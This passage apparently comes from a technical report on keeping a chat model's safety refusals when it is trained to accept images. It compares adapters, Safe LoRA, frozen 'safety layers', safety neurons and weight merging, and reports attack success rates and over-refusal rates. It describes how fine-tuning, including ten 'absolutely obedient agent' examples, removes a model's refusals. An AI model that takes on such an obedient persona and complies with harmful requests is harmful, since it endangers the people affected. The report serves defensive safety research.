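Developers also decide which matrices get an adapter. Hsu and colleagues used two attention matrices per layer, while Gulati and Raval adapted every linear layer. In both cases, training on harmful data undid the model's safety.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that when LoRA is used to teach refusals, the results depend on which weights it adapts. Adapting only the feed-forward part of each layer worked as well as adapting the attention matrices too. The best results came from adapting only one of the three feed-forward matrices, the up-projection, which expands the activation vector. Adapting 16 middle layers was often enough, but adapting early or late layers gave worse results.

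A developer adding vision instead wants to preserve existing refusals. If training changes refusals most easily in the middle layers, it might make sense to put no adapters there, which is similar to freezing safety layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results only suggest this, since they added refusals to reasoning models and never trained on images.

### When adapters act

An adapter doesn't have to act on everything the model processes. If $x_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$, the layer can compute

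$$y_i = Wx_i + g_i\,\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx_i$$

where $g_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. Ordinary LoRA uses $g_i = 1$ everywhere. Developers often add $BA$ into $W$ after training, which makes the model as fast as the original but removes the switch. The adapted weights then process every typed request, as they do in Zong and colleagues' LoRA models.

Setting $g_i = 1$ only for image tokens works like CogVLM's separate image weights. It protects text-only requests if $W$ stays frozen through every stage of training. InternLM-XComposer2 uses such adapters, called Partial LoRA, but its $W$ may not have stayed frozen. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists the InternLM-XComposer series among models that generally need fine-tuning of the base language model.

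Pantazopoulos and colleagues included an image with every request when they tested InternLM-XComposer2, so its adapters were always active. Their tests therefore can't show whether the model's refusals of text-only requests survived.

The switch can also depend on the whole request. If the request contains an image, $g_i = 1$ for every token, including the typed words, and otherwise $g_i = 0$. This gives the model more freedom to adapt its language processing to images, while text-only requests still use the original weights.

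#### Phi-4-multimodal

Microsoft used this arrangement in Phi-4-multimodal. The language model, Phi-4-Mini, has 3.8 billion weights, which stayed frozen during all of the visual and audio training. Images and audio each have their own encoder, projector and LoRA adapter. The vision adapter is small compared with the language model, about a tenth of its size, but it still has 370 million weights.

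Visual training had four stages. Microsoft first trained the projector alone on captions, then the projector and image encoder together. In the third stage, it added the vision adapter to the language model's linear layers and trained it with the projector and encoder on single-image instructions. The fourth stage used several images or video frames at a time and kept the encoder frozen. A later stage trained the vision parts again, on images combined with spoken questions.

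Microsoft ran most of the visual benchmarks itself, using the same procedure for every model. Some of the scores were:

| Benchmark | Phi-4-multimodal (5.6B) | Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2B) | InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 55.1 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 51.8 | 61.7 |
| MMBench | 86.7 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| BLINK | 61.3 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 55.3 | 62.4 |
| DocVQA | 93.2 | 69.3 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 90.9 |
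| Average of 15 benchmarks | 72.0 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

(DocVQA asks questions about scanned documents.)

Phi-4-multimodal was about as good as GPT-4o on average and beat models of similar size. Microsoft concludes that switchable adapters lose little visual ability compared with full fine-tuning. The scores are consistent with that, but the models compared also have different language backbones and training data. A direct test would fully fine-tune Phi-4-Mini on the same images, which Microsoft doesn't report doing. The scores do show that a frozen language model with large adapters can be competitive.

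Microsoft also states that performance on pure text is unchanged. By the formula it should be, since every switch is at 0. Its own safety tests nevertheless gave slightly different results for the two models, in percent:

| Text-only test | Phi-4-Mini | Phi-4-multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, English | 3.75 | 4.0 |
| Harmful responses, with known jailbreaks | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Harmful responses, average of eight languages | 3.91 | 5.06 |
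| XSTest, harmful questions refused | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 20.8 | 26.4 |

The differences are small, but the multimodal model had a higher rate of harmful responses in all eight languages. In these tests, GPT-4o played a hostile user in simulated conversations, so the two models may have faced different prompts. XSTest uses fixed questions, and the multimodal model refused 14 more of its 250 harmless questions than the other model did.

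Random sampling, a different system message or an adapter left switched on could account for some of this. A developer could check by turning off sampling and giving both models identical prompts, since the answers should then match almost word for word. In principle, the design preserves Phi-4-Mini's refusals exactly, but Microsoft's published tests don't quite confirm it.

On harmful requests with images, Microsoft scored models from 0 to 10, where higher is safer:

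| Test | Phi-4-multimodal | Phi-3.5-Vision | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | Qwen-VL-Chat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's internal test | 7.96 | 8.16 | 5.44 | 7.27 | 8.55 |
| RTVLM | 6.39 | 5.44 | 3.86 | 4.78 | 6.81 |
| VLGuard | 8.91 | 9.10 | 5.62 | 8.33 | 8.90 |

Phi-4-multimodal did much better than LLaVA-1.6 and about as well as Phi-3.5-Vision, which had received safety training with images. Microsoft also included safety examples in Phi-4-multimodal's visual instruction data, and these probably account for much of the result, as they did for Phi-3.5-Vision. The result can't be credited to the frozen language model, because the adapter is active whenever there is an image.

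Keeping the adapter separate also adds computation in every adapted layer for each request with an image. Microsoft could avoid this by merging the adapter into the original weights in advance, but then text-only requests would no longer run on the original weights.

### Correcting the update after training

Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues' method, keeps the adapter active on every request but alters it after training. It needs the weights of the chat model and of the base model from which its developers made it. For each adapted matrix, the difference

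$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

shows what chat training changed, including whatever it did for safety. The method treats the directions in $V$ as safe and checks how well the LoRA update $\Delta W$ agrees with them. The projection is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}$$

and $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ is the part of the update that lies within those directions. If the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $\hat{C}\,\Delta W$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the projected version replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays as it was.

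Suppose, in two dimensions, that chat training changed the output only along the first coordinate. An update of (1, 3) projects to (1, 0), and the similarity between the update and its projection is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. This is below a threshold of $\tau = 0.35$, so the method replaces the update with (1, 0). An update of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95, so the method keeps all of it, including the part outside the safe direction.

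In a real model, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix whenever $V$ is square and has full rank, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues normally use a faster approximation, $C = VV^{T}/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where the denominator is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. It takes under 0.01 seconds per layer instead of about 2 seconds. $C$ scales each direction according to how strongly chat training changed it, so it isn't strictly a projection and can shrink an update as well as redirect it.

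Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on text and compared plain LoRA with Safe LoRA. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 3.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and around 7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Usefulness" is ROUGE-1 for the summary rows, which measures word overlap with a reference summary as a percentage, and MT-Bench for the other rows, where GPT-4 gives a score from 1 to 10.

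| Chat model and training data | ASR: LoRA | ASR: Safe LoRA | Usefulness: LoRA | Usefulness: Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 harmful examples | 95.8 | 3.0 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama 2, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama 2, dialogue summaries only | 9.7 | 3.9 | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca (about 50,000 ordinary instructions) | 86.7 | 6.7 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
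| Llama 3, 100 harmful examples | 94.9 | 6.4 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama 3, dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 20.6 | 10.3 | 49.4 | 49.0 |

The results on purely harmful data are weak evidence for Safe LoRA. Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix in that test, and the resulting Llama 2 model scored almost the same as the original, which deleting the adapter would also have achieved. The summary results are better evidence because the model had something worth learning. Llama 2 scored 34% on summaries before training, and Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the improvement from training while removing most of the added harm. This required changing about 11% of the adapted matrices in Llama 2 and about 35% in Llama 3.

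The Alpaca row is the closest to visual instruction tuning, because that dataset is large and not deliberately harmful. Plain LoRA raised the ASR by 84 points, and Safe LoRA avoided 80 of them. The keyword count probably overstates the danger, because GPT-4 gave the plain LoRA model an average harmfulness score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Safe LoRA lowered that to 1.09, close to the original model's 1.06.

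All of these tests used text-only models, so they don't show how much the projection would reduce visual ability. Summarising dialogues may need only a small change to the weights, while learning to use images may need changes in many layers and directions, some of them outside $V$. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that methods that restrict weight changes, including Safe LoRA, often fail when models are trained to reason, because this requires longer training and larger updates. Visual instruction tuning could have the same problem.

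Safe LoRA would be easy to try because it needs no extra data or training. A developer could apply it to a finished LLaVA-1.5 LoRA model, using Vicuna and Llama 2 to calculate $V$, and gradually raise the threshold while measuring XSTest and MMBench scores. The trained projector would stay unchanged, since neither Vicuna nor Llama 2 has one.

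## Freezing only the layers that carry safety

Freezing the whole language model fully protects its answers to typed requests, but newly added parts must then learn everything about images. If refusals depend mainly on a few layers, a developer could freeze those and train the rest. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for text-only models. Lee and colleagues then tried it in visual training, where it prevented about a third of the loss in safety on text-only requests.

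Partial freezing can't give the exact guarantee that full freezing does. A frozen layer still performs its original operation, but training can change the input it receives from the layers below and how the layers above use its output, so only testing can show how much safety remains.

### How to find safety layers

Li and colleagues studied four chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini. They put every request into the same template, which ends with a colon, so the last token starts as the same vector for harmful and harmless requests. Attention then adds information from the request to that vector, layer by layer. The researchers looked for the layers where the last token's vectors for the two kinds of request begin to separate.

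This gives only a rough range. To refine it, they amplified groups of layers and watched how refusals changed. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Multiplying the layer's weights by a number slightly above 1 generally makes the added part, $f_\ell$, larger. If the layer contributes to refusals, the model should then refuse more often. Amplifying layers 7–12 of Llama 3 by a factor of 1.2 reduced the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Amplifying layers 6–12 also gave 9, so Li and colleagues couldn't use this count to find where the range began. They instead counted the harmless questions the model refused (over-refusal), because that number varied much more.

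With layers numbered from 0, the whole procedure is:

1. Give the chat model 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, and record the last token's vector after every layer.
2. At each layer, measure the angle between the vectors of a harmless and a harmful request, and subtract the angle between those of two harmless requests. Average this difference over 500 random draws.
3. Take as a first estimate the layers from the point where the difference appears to the point where it first levels off.
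4. Count how many of 721 harmless questions containing dangerous-sounding verbs the unmodified model refuses.
5. Amplify the estimated range and count again. Move the upper end up and down, and keep the position that produces the most refusals.
6. Adjust the lower end in the same way.
7. Fine-tune the model with the resulting layers frozen and all the others trainable.

Li and colleagues call the last step Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). The search takes little compute because the first four to eight tokens of an answer are enough to identify a refusal.

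Llama 2 refused 169 of the 721 harmless questions before any change. Amplifying its layers by 1.15 gave these counts:

| Upper end: layers amplified | Questions refused | Lower end: layers amplified | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| 9–14 | 237 | 6–14 | 297 |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The safety layers of Llama 2 are therefore 6–14, nine of its 32 layers. The lower boundary is fairly clear, since including layer 5 removed 108 refusals, but the upper one is less certain because including layer 15 changed the count by only 19. Amplification can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to safety, so a drop in refusals doesn't prove that the added layer plays no part in safety. At a factor of 1.5, for example, Llama 3 answered a question about how to kill time with repeated nonsense about making a smile.

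In the base versions of three of these models, before chat training, harmful and harmless requests did not separate in this way, which suggests that chat training creates the separation. But which layers are identified depends on the method. Li and colleagues mention that another research group, which removed layers and measured the loss of safety, identified entirely different layers in Llama-2-Chat. The effect of freezing the layers matters more than whether they are called "safety layers".

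### Freezing them in text-only training

Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 harmless examples, a mix of financial and general conversation. The figures are the percentages of 520 harmful AdvBench requests that each model then complied with.

| Chat model | Safety layers | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen | Layers below them frozen | Layers above them frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
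| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 1.3 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Freezing the safety layers gave a retained share between 0.83 and 0.90 in all four models. Freezing the layers below or above them helped little or made things worse. MMLU scores and the quality of answers on the new task stayed close to those of full fine-tuning.

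Li and colleagues also froze the same share of the model as SPPFT does, but chose individual neurons that earlier research had linked to safety. This barely helped. Llama 3 still answered 43.7% of the harmful requests, and Llama 2 did slightly worse than with full fine-tuning.

Freezing the safety layers gave less protection when the training data contained harmful examples. With 50 of them added to 1,000 normal ones, Llama 2 answered 7.9% of harmful requests with its safety layers frozen and 26.0% after full fine-tuning. With 200 added, the figures were 68.3% and 93.5%. The trainable layers can evidently learn to comply with harmful requests even when the safety layers are frozen.

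All these tests used direct requests and short training runs. Visual instruction tuning is much longer and gives the model a new kind of input.

### Which layers visual training changes most

Before freezing anything, Lee and colleagues compared Llama-2-Chat with the vision-language model they had built from it. They gave both models harmful questions and measured the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the last token at each layer. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

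The similarity was close to 1.0 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6–14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It decreased gradually as training continued. Lee and colleagues describe this as an analysis of the model's weights, but they measured activations.

The difference matters because a layer's activations also reflect changes to earlier layers. In an invented two-coordinate example, suppose the chat model's vector after layer 6 is (1, 0), and training changes layer 6 so that it produces (1, 1) instead. The similarity between the two vectors is 0.71. Layer 7, which training leaves unchanged, doubles the second coordinate. Its outputs before and after training are therefore (1, 0) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.45. Similarity is lower at layer 7 than at layer 6, even though training changed only layer 6.

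The deepest layers also prepare the next word. If the chat model is about to write "I cannot" and the adapted model is about to write "Sure", their last vectors should differ a lot, whichever layers caused the difference. Low similarity in the deepest layers may therefore be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause.

Cosine similarity also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. A small shift along the refusal direction could remove refusals, while a large shift at right angles to it might leave them intact. Freezing the least similar layers would mean freezing those near the output, and Lee and colleagues' next experiment suggests that this would be a mistake.

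### Freezing layers during visual training

Lee and colleagues repeated visual instruction tuning on Llama-2-Chat 7B with different groups of layers frozen. They took the choice of layers 6–14 from Li and colleagues and confirmed after training that their weights hadn't changed. The figures are percentages.

| Layers frozen | Text-only ASR | XSTest, harmless questions refused | Image-request ASR | Visual accuracy |
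|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 25.1 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 21.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 27.4 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 26.1 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6–14 was the only option that improved text-only safety, and it did not reduce visual accuracy. Freezing 17 layers at the top was worse for safety than freezing these nine, so the number of frozen layers can't explain the result. Freezing those upper layers also lowered visual accuracy by 16 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model needs them to learn high-level combinations of images and text.

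The chat model's own text-only ASR was 10.4%. The retained share is therefore

$$R = \frac{58.6 - 41.3}{58.6 - 10.4} = \frac{17.3}{48.2} \approx 0.36$$

However, Lee and colleagues' main results table gives the fully fine-tuned model an ASR of 54.4%, not 58.6%. With that baseline, the retained share is

$$R = \frac{54.4 - 41.3}{54.4 - 10.4} = \frac{13.1}{44.0} \approx 0.30$$

The 58.6% may come from a separate training run, or the table's first row may mix figures from two models. The row's three safety figures (58.6, 25.1 and 97.3) nearly match those for the adapted Vicuna (58.7, 25.3 and 97.3), but its visual accuracy, 64.3, matches the adapted Llama model's. If the row does mix two models, 30% is the better estimate. With either baseline, freezing layers 6–14 helps, and the other two choices make safety worse.

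Even by the higher estimate, most of the safety loss remains. The protected model gave unsafe responses to about four in ten harmful typed requests, compared with one in ten for Llama-2-Chat. It also lost most of Llama-2-Chat's excessive caution, refusing 27.4% of XSTest's harmless questions instead of 68.0%.

On image requests, 91.5% of responses were still unsafe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the safety knowledge kept from the chat model mostly concerns text.

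The same method did somewhat less for Vicuna:

| Model | Text-only ASR | XSTest, harmless questions refused | Image-request ASR | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 11.6 | 27.3 | – | – |
| Adapted, full fine-tuning | 58.7 | 25.3 | 97.3 | 61.1 |
| Adapted, safety layers frozen | 47.6 | 29.6 | 93.7 | 60.0 |

The retained share is 11.1 of 47.1 points, or about 0.24. Lee and colleagues presumably froze layers 6–14 here too, since Vicuna has the same architecture as Llama 2, but Li and colleagues never located safety layers in Vicuna. The fully fine-tuned baseline may also be the public LLaVA-1.5, which was trained on unfiltered data, in which case part of the 11-point gain could come from cleaner data.

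These retained shares of 0.24 to 0.36 are far below the 0.83 to 0.90 that Li and colleagues obtained on text. The visual run was much longer, which gave the trainable layers more time to change. The tests also differed. Li and colleagues used AdvBench's direct requests, while WildJailbreak's disguised requests dominate Lee and colleagues' average. Freezing might protect refusals of direct requests better than that average suggests.

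### A text-only result that favours the bottom layers

A later experiment seems to contradict both studies. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples, none explicitly toxic, in which the model plays "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. In one, the user addresses the model as AOA and asks for something funny about cats, and the model announces its obedience before telling a joke.

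After ten training steps, the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.80%. When Zheng and colleagues froze the input embeddings and the bottom three layers, it rose to 79.61%. When they froze the bottom six layers, it rose to 1.15%, a retained share of 0.99. They ran each experiment three times, and the six-layer result varied little.

The bottom six layers are layers 0–5, the ones whose freezing gave the highest text-only ASR in Lee and colleagues' test.

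#### Forgetting that ten examples can reverse

Zheng and colleagues argue that the obedient model had not lost the ability to refuse. They gave the original chat model ten harmful requests that were not from AdvBench, collected its refusals, and trained the obedient model on them. The rate fell from 99.80% to 0.77%. They use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases like this, where a model still has an ability but no longer applies it.

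A model that refused everything would also score close to 0%, and the paper doesn't report how the recovered model handled harmless requests. But the idea fits the evidence that image requests bypass an intact refusal mechanism, which a few hundred examples can reconnect.

They studied the process more closely in a small model trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. It first learned to answer questions about them, then about 20,000 new people. Within about 150 steps of the second task, accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Yet after the second task was finished, retraining on half of the original questions brought accuracy on the other half up to 96%, so the model had kept most of the knowledge.

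In that model, early training on the second task undid what the model had learned about answering from the first, and the bottom layers contributed heavily to this. Freezing them raised the final accuracy on the first task from 11% to as much as 44%. Keeping 20% of the old data in the training mix raised it to 77%. This is a reason to add safety examples to the visual training data rather than rely on frozen layers alone.

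#### What could reconcile the results

The other two studies also froze layers 0–5 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a non-refusal or an unsafe response at the end of each run. The step counts for the longer runs are estimates based on the number of examples and the batch size.

| Training data | Training steps | Full fine-tuning | Layers 0–5 frozen |
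|---|---|---|---|
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 10 | 99.80 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 ordinary text examples | about 750 | 10.58 | 33.65 |
| 4,000 text examples with a fixed opening | about 3,000 | 58.85 | 70.96 |
| Visual instruction data | about 10,000 | 58.6 | 65.3 |

Images can't be the whole explanation, because freezing the bottom layers also made safety worse in Li and colleagues' text-only experiments (the two middle rows).

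How well freezing works may depend on the type of training data. The ten examples taught the model to answer a particular form of address with a set declaration of obedience, and the harmful test requests used the same form of address. Freezing the embeddings and bottom layers might make that link harder to learn. The 4,000 examples in the third row also taught a fixed opening, "Sure, the answer is:", but their requests contained no special phrase, so a fixed opening alone doesn't explain why freezing worked so well in the first row.

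Training length is a more likely explanation. With the bottom six layers frozen, ten steps may have been too few for the others to learn the new behaviour. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the protected model still took on the obedient role with harmless requests. If it had learned nothing, it would have kept refusing harmful requests anyway. In the biography experiment, freezing more layers made the model learn the new task more slowly, and considerable forgetting then appeared late in training. Visual instruction tuning may continue long past that point.

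The amount of data could also have its own effect, but in these experiments it increases with the number of steps. Training on the same ten examples for several hundred steps would help separate the two effects. Li and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with a learning rate 15 times that of Lee and colleagues. Neither team mentions freezing the input embeddings when it froze layers 0–5.

Zheng and colleagues say they do not mean their safety result to present freezing as a defence against jailbreaks. They also recommend freezing fewer layers when new tasks bring unfamiliar formats or knowledge. When they taught Llama 3 new facts in ten successive batches, freezing the bottom six layers throughout lowered the final score from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing only the bottom layer after the first batch raised it to 70.9%. Images bring both a new format and new knowledge, so the 1.15% is a poor guide to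 what freezing the bottom layers would do in visual training.

A natural next test would combine the two ranges by freezing the input embeddings and layers 0–14. A typed request would then produce exactly the same activations as in the chat model up to layer 14, so the safety layers would receive the same inputs as before. Refusals might still weaken, because training could change how layers 15–31 use those activations. The upper layers, whose freezing badly damaged vision, would stay trainable. None of the three studies reports a safety test of this combination.

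### Single layers and individual neurons

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for the single layer with the greatest influence on refusals. They multiplied one layer's weights by $1+\alpha$ and then by $1-\alpha$, and counted refusals of harmless questions each time. With $c_\ell^{+}$ and $c_\ell^{-}$ for the two counts, a layer's sensitivity is

$$k_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha) - c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

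The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. The search began at the 11th layer, so it left out most of the 6–12 range that the earlier study found in Llama 3. The numbering appears to start from 0, which would put the 13th layer just outside that range.

They used the layer to filter training data, not to decide what to freeze. They scored each example by whether its activations at that layer were more like those of harmful answers or those of refusals. Training Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, that scored closest to harmful answers raised its attack success rate on the HarmBench safety test from 3.5% to 39.0%, compared with 18.5% after training on random examples.

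Filtering real training sets had smaller effects. After Llama 3 was trained on programming data, its ASR on another benchmark was 22.0% with filtering and 28.0% in the random baseline. Filtering made no difference for Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics data.

This method aims to protect a model during training, but it was tested only on text. It might find visual examples that look harmless and get past Llama Guard but weaken refusals. A developer would first have to check that the scores still work when an image shifts the activations.

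In *One Anchor for All* (July 2026), Shi, Shen and colleagues looked for individual neurons involved in safety across languages and across text and images. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and it adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to how active it is. The researchers gave finished vision-language models harmful text with a safe image, safe text with a harmful image, and pairs in which both were safe.

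In each layer, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the output for each kind of input. They removed those that also ranked highly on safe inputs, then kept only those that responded to both harmful text and harmful images and were shared by English and at least one other language. In one experiment, switching off these neurons raised the ASR from 30.7% to 50.4% when the harm was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 51.0% when it was mainly in the text. Switching off random neurons changed these figures by less than 3 points. Scores on MMMU, a college-level visual test, hardly changed with either set switched off.

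Shi and colleagues then trained only these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's weights, on safety examples in English. The table gives ASRs in percent, averaged over six languages. Every test included an image.

| Model | Harm mainly in image: before | After | Harm mainly in text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.8 | 6.1 | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.0 | 5.9 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
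| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7 | 8.1 | 18.4 | 5.9 |

This method repairs safety after visual training rather than protecting it during training. The search needs a model that already accepts images, so a developer can't use it to choose which neurons of a text-only chat model to freeze beforehand. A developer could freeze neurons found from text alone, but when Li and colleagues froze scattered safety neurons, they prevented almost none of the safety loss.

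## Interpolating back towards the original chat model

Developers have to choose freezing or LoRA before training starts, but they can merge weights after it ends. The simplest merge moves the adapted language backbone part of the way back towards the original chat model by averaging the two sets of weights. Developers need to have kept the chat model, but they don't need any data or further training. In vision-language models, such merges have restored much of the language ability that visual training removed, with little loss of visual ability. There seem to be no published tests of whether they also restore refusals, so the evidence for that comes from text-only models.

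### Averaging the weights

Let $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ be the chat model's weights and $\theta_{\text{VL}}$ the backbone's weights after visual training. Interpolation gives

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{VL}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the chat model's share. The same calculation applies to each weight separately. Here it is for three invented weights with $\lambda = 0.6$:

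| Weight | Chat model | Adapted backbone | Change in training | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 0.66 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The changes in the fourth column form the task vector, $\Delta = \theta_{\text{VL}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}$. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta$$

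So interpolation keeps the direction of the change and shrinks its size, here to 40%. If the developer trained the backbone with LoRA, the task vector is the adapter's contribution, and interpolation only requires scaling it by $1-\lambda$.

Both forms of the equation predate vision-language assistants like LLaVA. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the first as WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They interpolated fine-tuned models with their base model to make them more robust, according to *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025). Ilharco and colleagues developed the second, task arithmetic, which changes what a model can do by adding, subtracting or combining task vectors.

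### What the two models must share

Averaging two weights makes sense only if each has the same function in its own model, so the two architectures must match, with the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes.

A shared starting point matters just as much. Suppose one network's first unit detects colour and its second detects shape, while another network has these roles reversed. Both networks work equally well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each detect a mix of colour and shape. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that fine-tuning from the same weights largely avoids this, because each unit tends to keep its original role.

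They also give a bound on what averaging can cost. If $\ell$ is the loss on some set of examples and $S$ limits how sharply the loss curves, then

$$\ell\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{S}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Models that stay close together lose little when averaged. If training moves them twice as far apart, the bound on that loss is four times as large, so the guarantee is weaker after a long visual training run than after a short one. The bound also covers only average loss, and a model could keep a low loss on ordinary text while answering harmful requests more often.

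The vocabularies have to match as well, because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to one token. Developers sometimes add tokens for visual training, such as markers for the start and end of an image. The chat model has no rows for these, so the merged model has to keep the adapted model's rows. It also has to keep the adapted model's image encoder, projector and any added visual layers, because the chat model has none of these.

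If the language model stayed frozen throughout, $\Delta$ is zero and there is nothing to merge.

### The two ends

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the adapted model, with its visual skill and weakened refusals. Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores every language weight to its original value, so a typed request gets the chat model's answer, the retained share is 1, and any over-refusal returns.

The problem at $\lambda = 1$ is that the projector was trained during visual instruction tuning to supply vectors to a backbone that was changing along with it, but must now supply them to the original backbone. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) measured the damage in models built on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by restoring the original language model and leaving the encoder and projector unchanged.

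| Benchmark | Llama 3, adapted | Llama 3, original put back | Mistral, adapted | Mistral, original put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 71.2 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 53.8 |
| MMMU | 41.6 | 37.0 | 35.6 | 29.0 |
| ScienceQA | 54.2 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| MMBench, English | 81.2 | 73.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 74.4 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 47.8 |
| GQA | 66.0 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 3.4 |
| Average | 64.8 | 48.6 | 63.1 | 32.5 |

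(GQA asks about objects in photographs and how they relate to each other.)

The score of 61.2% on MMBench suggests that these models could still use some visual information. Much of the drop probably comes from how they answered, since the benchmarks required exact matches and even guessing on ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice, would score well above 0%. One of the wrong answers that Yu and Ananiadou list is "I cannot directly see the image or the answer choices".

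That kind of answer would also distort a safety test, because it contains a stock refusal phrase that keyword matching would count as a refusal if the request were harmful. A merge close to the chat model could therefore get a low image-request ASR just because it no longer used the image.

Developers who saved the projector from the first training stage can also combine it with the original chat model. This recreates the fully frozen design, since that projector was trained with the chat model frozen. They could also interpolate between the first-stage and final projectors as $\lambda$ increases, since the final projector was trained starting from the first-stage one.

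Refusals may not return steadily as $\lambda$ rises from 0 (the adapted model) to 1 (the chat model). Suppose a harmful request has a refusal score of 5 in the chat model and 2 in the adapted one, and the model refuses when the score reaches 3. If the score changed linearly with $\lambda$, the model would start refusing at $\lambda = 1/3$. Another request might need $\lambda = 0.9$. Real networks aren't linear, so the only way to find where refusals return is to test several values of $\lambda$.

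Interpolation is even less certain to restore safety on requests with images. It may undo some of the tendency to comply that the model acquired in visual training, but it can't remove the shift in activations that Liu and colleagues traced to the image itself, because that shift can happen with the original weights too.

### Partial merges in vision-language models

*Aya Vision* (Dash, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough use of the method, in two models with 8 and 32 billion weights built at Cohere for 23 languages. The team started from chat models that had already been through preference training, and later merged each adapted backbone with the chat model it came from. Their formula gives the adapted weights a share of 0.4, which is $\lambda = 0.6$ in this report's notation, so the released models are closer to the original chat models than to the visually trained ones.

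The merge was expected to help with text, but it helped with images too. The 8B model's answers about images beat those of Pangea-7B, another multilingual model, in 58.1% of comparisons before merging and 70.0% afterwards. Visual question-answering accuracy improved only slightly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the open-ended answers, so a likely reason for the higher win rate is better writing rather than better image understanding.

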